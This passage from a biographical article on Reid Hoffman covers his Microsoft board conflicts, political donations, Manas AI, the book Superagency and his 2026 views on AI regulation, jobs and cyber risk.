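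The same problem arose with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Hoffman said in October 2025 that Greylock had invested in it. The next month Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing. In March 2026, the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative shareholder group, noted that Microsoft's report for that quarter mentioned neither Hoffman nor Anthropic among its related-party dealings. Microsoft had repeatedly disclosed his connection to Inflection in such reports. NLPC's *Does Reid Hoffman Have an Undisclosed Conflict of Interest* added that it was not publicly known whether he had recused himself.

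NLPC is a partisan critic, but its question about recusal is fair. Its suggestion that Microsoft broke disclosure rules is harder to support. Hoffman had co-founded Inflection and served on its board, whereas NLPC identified only an indirect interest in Anthropic through Greylock. Microsoft would have had to disclose that interest if it was material, and NLPC did not know its size.

### Shareholder opposition and political giving

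NLPC urged shareholders to vote against Hoffman each year from 2023 to 2025. It objected to his conflicts of interest, his conduct and his politics.

Hoffman is one of the Democrats' most prominent donors in the technology industry. He supplied half of the $35 million that launched Alloy, a company set up in 2018 to exchange data with Democratic groups. Alloy closed in 2021. He later gave at least $500,000 to Mainstream Democrats, a political fund that supported moderate candidates. In 2024 he backed Joe Biden's re-election campaign and then Kamala Harris. He also helped pay for the writer E. Jean Carroll's lawsuit against Donald Trump, in which a jury awarded her $5 million in 2023.

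In 2017, $100,000 of Hoffman's money reached a project that copied Russian disinformation tactics during a Senate election in Alabama. According to NLPC's *Microsoft’s Board Committee Charter Should Get Reid Hoffman Removed from Building*, the project set up fake conservative Facebook pages. Hoffman apologised in 2018 and said he had not known what the organisation he funded was doing.

NLPC also cites a remark Hoffman made in July 2024, days before a gunman tried to kill Trump, that he wished he had made Trump "an actual martyr". Hoffman said he was echoing a word someone in the audience had used. The group argues that this record makes him unfit for a committee that oversees digital safety and political spending. The Alabama project is relevant to that work even if Hoffman did not know its methods. His ordinary donations are a weaker objection because he spent his own money, not Microsoft's.

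Shareholders re-elected him every time. In December 2025 he received 99.07% of the votes cast for or against him (Microsoft, 2025), while Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, received 93.46%. The campaign clearly failed to persuade large investors, but the vote is poor evidence that Microsoft handled his conflicts well, because shareholders rarely vote directors out. Berger also told Meyer that conflicts of this kind are not generally a priority for shareholders.

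Hoffman says his dealings with the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein were limited to raising money for the MIT Media Lab and included a 2014 visit to Epstein's island that he regrets, according to GeekWire (2026). Documents released from the federal Epstein files pointed to more contact than he had acknowledged. After Trump demanded an inquiry, the Justice Department announced in November 2025 that it would look into Epstein's links with Democrats, including Hoffman. GeekWire reported that nobody had accused Hoffman of wrongdoing as of June 2026. He has called the scrutiny baseless and politically motivated.

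### Manas AI

In January 2025 Hoffman and the cancer researcher Siddhartha Mukherjee launched Manas AI, which uses AI to look for cancer drugs. According to The Next Web (2026), it started with about $25 million and had raised more than $50 million by June 2026, which is far less than Inflection's $1.5 billion.

Manas looks for small molecules, the kind of compound found in most pills. A useful one has to attach to a particular target in the body, often a protein that helps a cancer grow, without doing too much harm elsewhere. There are too many possible molecules for chemists to make and test them all. Manas's software proposes candidates, and its computational chemists, who study molecules with computer models, judge which are promising. Any drug company then has to make the best candidates and test them in the laboratory, in animals and finally in patients.

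Hoffman argues that a general chatbot cannot replace this work. He told Masters of Scale that nobody can just ask Claude for a molecule that cures leukaemia. He advises founders to avoid businesses that only add a thin layer to someone else's model, because the model's maker can easily offer the same product. In his view, a company is safer if it has data or expertise that the AI labs lack.

In June 2026, Hoffman said that over the previous couple of months the software had proposed some small molecules that made the company's chemists think "that could work". This is encouraging, but the results were at the earliest stage, and he was a founder reporting his own staff's reaction. He did not name a molecule or its target, and he cited no laboratory or patient data. Many candidates that look good on a computer fail when chemists test them.

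He nevertheless gave this progress as his reason for leaving Microsoft's board. He told Nadella he needed to get back to "founder mode", meaning working directly on building a company, according to Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft’s Board* (2026).

### Roles in December 2026

Hoffman informed Microsoft on 2 June 2026 that he would not stand for re-election to its board. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026), which announced the decision, cites no disagreement with management. He remains a director until the annual meeting on 8 December 2026. Microsoft has nominated John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, to join the board (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*).

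In August 2023 Hoffman said he would not be a general partner, one of the people who run a fund, in Greylock's future funds, but he stayed on as a venture partner. As of 2026 he also chairs Village Global, another venture capital firm. Microsoft's 2024 notice also listed him as a director of two public companies, the self-driving technology company Aurora Innovation and the electric aircraft maker Joby Aviation.

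In September 2026 he announced that he was joining Mosaic Ventures as an advisory partner. The London firm invests in young European AI companies, and he will introduce the founders it backs to people, companies and investors in Silicon Valley. *Reid Hoffman joins Mosaic Ventures as an advisory partner* (Dina, 2026) reports that Hoffman has invested in Mosaic since it began and that Mosaic owns part of his own company, Manas.

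Hoffman also has stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By June 2026 both companies had filed to sell shares to the public. Hoffman, who stands to gain if both succeed, rejects the idea that only one of them can win and says there is plenty of room for both.

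## Books and public positions on AI, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, Hoffman published *Impromptu*, a book written with GPT-4, the day after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI had given him early access to it the previous summer. He also left OpenAI's board that March.

### Writing and talking with AI

Much of *Impromptu* consists of Hoffman's questions, GPT-4's answers and his comments on them. He asked about education, journalism, criminal justice and creative work, and devoted a chapter to the model's fabrications. He wanted to show that a person could think through a subject with a language model and still control the result. The book shows this for a well-informed user who could catch many of the errors, but someone new to a subject would miss more of them.

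That month he also started *Possible*, a podcast he hosts with Aria Finger, former chief executive of the youth organisation DoSomething.org. They ask guests what the future could look like if people use technology well. One guest was Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design. The group later rebroadcast the conversation as *FEED DROP*. It admitted that the pairing might surprise its listeners, because it had criticised the "move fast" mentality that Hoffman had championed.

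In April 2024 Hoffman released a video in which he interviewed an AI copy of himself, a chatbot with an artificial voice and face that drew on about twenty years of his books, speeches and podcasts. He said he wanted to see whether talking to it would give him new insight into how he thinks. But a chatbot built from what he has already said is better suited to summarising his views than to challenging them. The video was more useful as an open demonstration of deepfakes, which many people know mainly from fraud.

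### Against a pause

A week after *Impromptu* appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it. Hoffman opposed a pause, partly because it would make people wait longer for benefits such as a medical assistant or a tutor on every phone.

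At the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference in December 2023, Hoffman said that if society had considered only crashes and injuries, it would have no cars today and would be worse off. He said people should pay attention to AI's risks, but "the real important thing is to not fumble the future" (Fortune, 2023).

Hoffman's comparison with the car makes a pause look more harmful than it would have been. The letter asked for six months, and society would still have cars if they had been delayed that long. His point works better against people who would wait for proof that AI is safe, since nobody could have proved that the car was safe.

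### The argument of *Superagency*

Hoffman developed the comparison in *Superagency* (January 2025), written with the technology writer Greg Beato. They sort the people who argue about AI into four camps:

| Camp | What they expect | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Doomers | AI could escape human control and destroy humanity | Development stopped or drastically slowed |
| Gloomers | AI will cost jobs, spread disinformation and entrench bias, and talk of extinction distracts from this | Strict rules and official approval before release |
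| Zoomers | The benefits will far outweigh any harm | As little regulation as possible |
| Bloomers | The benefits can be enormous, but people have to steer towards them | Wide release, public participation and correction along the way |

Hoffman calls himself a "bloomer" in Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future*. His way of grouping people by their views on AI favours his own camp, which seems to be the only one with both hopes and worries. But somebody can expect enormous benefits from AI and still think the risk of extinction is high enough to justify slowing down.

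The book's argument begins with agency, people's ability to make choices and act on them. Hoffman and Beato think that most fears about AI, whether of unemployment, surveillance or manipulation, are fundamentally fears of losing agency. They point out that earlier technologies caused similar alarm. Next Big Idea Club's *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, which presents the book's main ideas, gives the example of automation in the 1950s, when the numbers of bakers, meatcutters and car workers were falling. In 1961 *Time* reported that labour experts believed automation would keep adding to the "permanently unemployed" unless business, unions and government intervened. By the mid-1960s, congressional subcommittees regularly held hearings on whether mainframe computers threatened privacy and free will.

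Mass permanent unemployment did not follow, but this is weaker evidence for optimism than it looks, because the experts had predicted what would happen without intervention, and Congress intervened in 1962 with a law to retrain workers whose jobs had disappeared. The alarm may have been exaggerated, or it may have helped prevent mass unemployment.

Hoffman and Beato then argue that new technology usually widens agency. A car lets its owner live further from work, and it also helps people who don't drive, because a doctor can reach them at home. Hoffman calls this effect "superagency", meaning that many people gain new abilities from a technology at once and benefit from each other's gains. He and Beato expect AI to do something similar for knowledge. They compare it to satellite navigation because a person with a confusing lease or diagnosis chooses the goal and the AI helps them reach it.

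They also argue that nobody can work out a technology's uses and dangers in advance, so developers should practise iterative deployment, which means releasing it early and in steps, then correcting it based on how people use it. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT. In their view, speed can make a product safer because frequent releases let developers fix faults sooner.

Hoffman wants democratic countries to lead in AI so that their values shape it. He told Goldman in January 2025 that a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek showed why the US had to stay ahead. He also saw a risk that people would misuse openly available models. This is a problem for iterative deployment because a developer can correct a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

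### Does the car example work?

Cars did become much safer with use. In the US, deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 24 in 1921 to fewer than two today. But the improvement came from outside pressure as well as from manufacturers fixing what went wrong. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused manufacturers of neglecting known dangers, and Congress passed a federal safety law the following year. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, some sixty years after the Model T went on sale. The history supports learning from use, but also the outside critics and binding rules that gloomers ask for.

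A harder objection concerns existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Long before Hoffman's book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot deal with such risks, because there would be no opportunity to learn from the error. After a fatal car crash, engineers, regulators and other drivers are still alive to prevent the next one. The car is therefore a poor model for existential risks from AI, though a good one for survivable mistakes such as bad medical advice.

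Hoffman usually replies that AI is only one of several existential risks and may reduce the others, for example by helping to stop a pandemic. He made a similar argument to The Washington Post in September 2026. According to a summary by the Russian news agency Prime, he accepted that people could use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but said it could also strengthen cyber defence and speed up vaccine development.

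This is a fair reason to consider the harm a delay might do, but it doesn't fix the problem with the car example. Whether AI lowers the total risk depends on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe itself, and developers cannot safely test this through iterative deployment. Iterative deployment can provide early warnings, because weaker models may show dangerous behaviour while people can still correct it, but this works only if developers are prepared to stop when they see the warning.

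### How people received the book

The historian Yuval Noah Harari called *Superagency* fascinating and insightful, although he disagreed with some of its main arguments and could only hope they were right. Quartz was also fairly sympathetic, presenting the book as a case for AI's potential that acknowledged the need for thoughtful development.

Hoffman has a financial interest in what he recommends. He invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, and both gain if governments let them release products quickly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*, noted this interest when reporting Hoffman's views on the AI market. This interest does not refute his arguments about the car or about agency, which readers can check for themselves. It matters more when he asks them to trust his reading of uncertain evidence, as he did several times in 2026.

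### Jobs, electricity and public ownership

In an interview about his predictions for 2026, published as Every's *Transcript*, Hoffman discussed why the debate about AI might get uglier that year. By April he was complaining that "just about everything is going to be blamed on AI". He gave the example of electricity, saying that rising prices had "no correlation with the data centers", according to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026).

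In June he made a similar argument about jobs, telling Masters of Scale that the market for entry-level workers was weak, but "not really because of AI". He blamed global turbulence that made it hard for businesses to plan, excessive hiring during the pandemic, and disappointment with remote work. He thought graduates who booed AI were making a mistake, because they could offer employers better knowledge of it than older staff had.

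Lichtenberg contrasted these remarks with estimates from Goldman Sachs, which said in April that AI was removing about 16,000 net American jobs a month. By June its estimate had fallen to 11,000, with young workers disproportionately affected. These losses are small relative to the American workforce, so Hoffman may well be right that AI was not the main cause of the slump, but they give graduates more reason for concern than he acknowledged.

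Hoffman was more open to sharing AI's profits. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed taxing the largest AI companies to build up a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, while Trump had suggested that the government take stakes in some AI businesses. Hoffman liked the idea of a fund, citing Norway's and Singapore's, but objected to the state simply taking a percentage of private companies. He suggested that the government buy shares at the most recent market price, preferably with the companies' consent. Taxpayers would then gain if the shares rose but lose if AI companies turned out to be overvalued, as Hoffman expects some to be.

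### The government's action against Anthropic

That June, the US government used an export control order to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew them from the market. Lichtenberg reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had warned about a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic was already working on the problem.

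Hoffman thought the government should watch for major threats such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and intervene when necessary. He accepted that Anthropic's models might really differ from OpenAI's, but he saw no principle that would let a company predict when the government would act. It looked to him as though officials had quarrelled with Anthropic and decided to "hit them with a stick". He called this way of applying the rules autocratic.

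Hoffman had a financial interest as an investor in Anthropic, but he also had a stake in OpenAI, which the order spared, and his complaint would apply to any company. Public rules would also help the government, because developers could test for the specific dangers that would lead it to intervene.

### "AI for All Americans"

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most powerful models. Sam Altman and Musk supported him. Hoffman responded four days later with *AI for All Americans*, an essay in his newsletter.

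Hoffman wrote that there is "genuine existential risk" and that experts are debating it in good faith. He mentioned researchers who had resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic in protest, and said that companies that warn people about risks to their jobs and lives cannot ask them to welcome AI on faith. He praised Amodei's plan to slow advances, put independent evaluators inside the labs and coordinate safety requirements across governments. He also welcomed Altman's agreement on pacing and evaluators. But he said their proposals did not explain how AI's benefits would reach ordinary Americans.

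*Superagency* had described four camps, but by now Hoffman described two extremes and placed himself between them. He criticised "extreme accelerationists" for asking other people to endure the hardships of rapid change while they wait for abundance. He criticised "extreme decelerationists" for wanting a complete moratorium on development. He considers the global cooperation this would require unrealistic, and argues that if only well-intentioned developers stopped, power would pass to less accountable ones and to hostile countries such as China.

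The second objection is strong against a moratorium that binds only American companies. Its strength against an international one depends on whether countries could agree to it and check that others were complying. Hoffman calls this unrealistic without explaining why, yet he applauds a plan to coordinate safety requirements, which would also require governments to cooperate. His position makes sense if limited agreements are easier to reach than a complete stop, which is plausible, but he needs to argue for it.

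His alternative is what he calls the dual mandate. The US should pursue both broad prosperity and American leadership in AI, while keeping the public safe. He thinks decisions over the next 36 months will be crucial. In the essay and his interview with The Washington Post, he made several concrete proposals:

- Americans would get free AI assistants to help them with health, education and legal questions.
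- Government would use AI more widely in public services.
- Communities would decide whether to accept a data centre, and local governments would negotiate the terms in public.
- Companies would give residents legally binding benefits in return, such as lower electricity bills, guaranteed jobs, investment in roads and other infrastructure, and tax relief.
- The agreements would also protect local water and air and limit noise.

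The free assistants build on Hoffman's *What if everyone could afford an expert?*, published in June, which describes a world where billions of people have their own AI doctor, lawyer and tutor. They fit his view that AI gives people more agency. They could also bring business to companies he has invested in, if the government paid those companies to provide the assistants.

He is most specific about data centres. He describes developers who ask a town for a thirty-year tax reduction and a confidentiality agreement, and leave its residents to pay for new power lines. He says people are right to reject such a deal, but that if they block every project without negotiating, they give up possible jobs and tax revenue, and the computing capacity goes elsewhere. A town can demand only so much, because a company that dislikes the terms can try the next town. Towns could win binding benefits more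 easily if states set a minimum that applied everywhere.

The September passage also contradicts what Hoffman said about electricity in April. In September he wrote that data centres had raised costs by 20% in places like New Jersey, and he criticised accelerationists for denying the connection. Both statements might be true if prices rose locally but not nationally, but he made no such distinction in April. The September statement is more specific and runs against his interests as an investor.

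### Cyberattacks and slowing down

Hoffman's other main concern in 2026 was security. In July he published *Asymmetric Cyber Warfare is Here*, warning that attackers benefit from AI sooner than defenders do. He thinks the dangerous period before defenders catch up has already started.

He returned to the subject on 7 December at Fortune Brainstorm AI, where he predicted a "cyber hurricane" in 2027. Asked whether AI's skill at mathematics would force a rewrite of the encryption that protects the internet, he put the chance at "above 0%". He said the algorithms would need regular replacement and that encryption built into chips would take longest to fix.

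He also discussed attacks in October that had heated supermarket refrigerators across France. France blamed a unit linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denied it. Hoffman, who said he had no inside information, thought the attackers had probably used openly available models stripped of their safety limits. If he is right, a pause at American laboratories would not have stopped them from using those models. He wants more computing power to go into defence instead.

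At the same event, he rejected the hope that slowing down now would let people predict the future perfectly. Lichtenberg quoted him as saying, "It's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities." This seems to conflict with his praise for Amodei's plan in September. The two statements are compatible if he accepts a slower pace for testing models and fixing known faults, and rejects it only as a way to forecast what AI will do to society, but he did not draw that distinction on stage.

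This matters because the plan he praised does not depend on perfect prediction. Evaluators need time to find out what a model can do before its developer releases it or builds a stronger one. Hoffman's own account of cyber warfare provides another reason to wait. If attackers benefit first, developers could delay a new model's general release by some weeks so that defenders get it before everyone else.

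In 2023, Hoffman treated AI's risks mainly as something to accept for the sake of progress. He now calls existential risk real, supports outside evaluators, expects serious attacks within a year, and gives far more attention to who will pay for the transition. He still opposes a general halt and believes that people learn to handle a technology mostly by using it.
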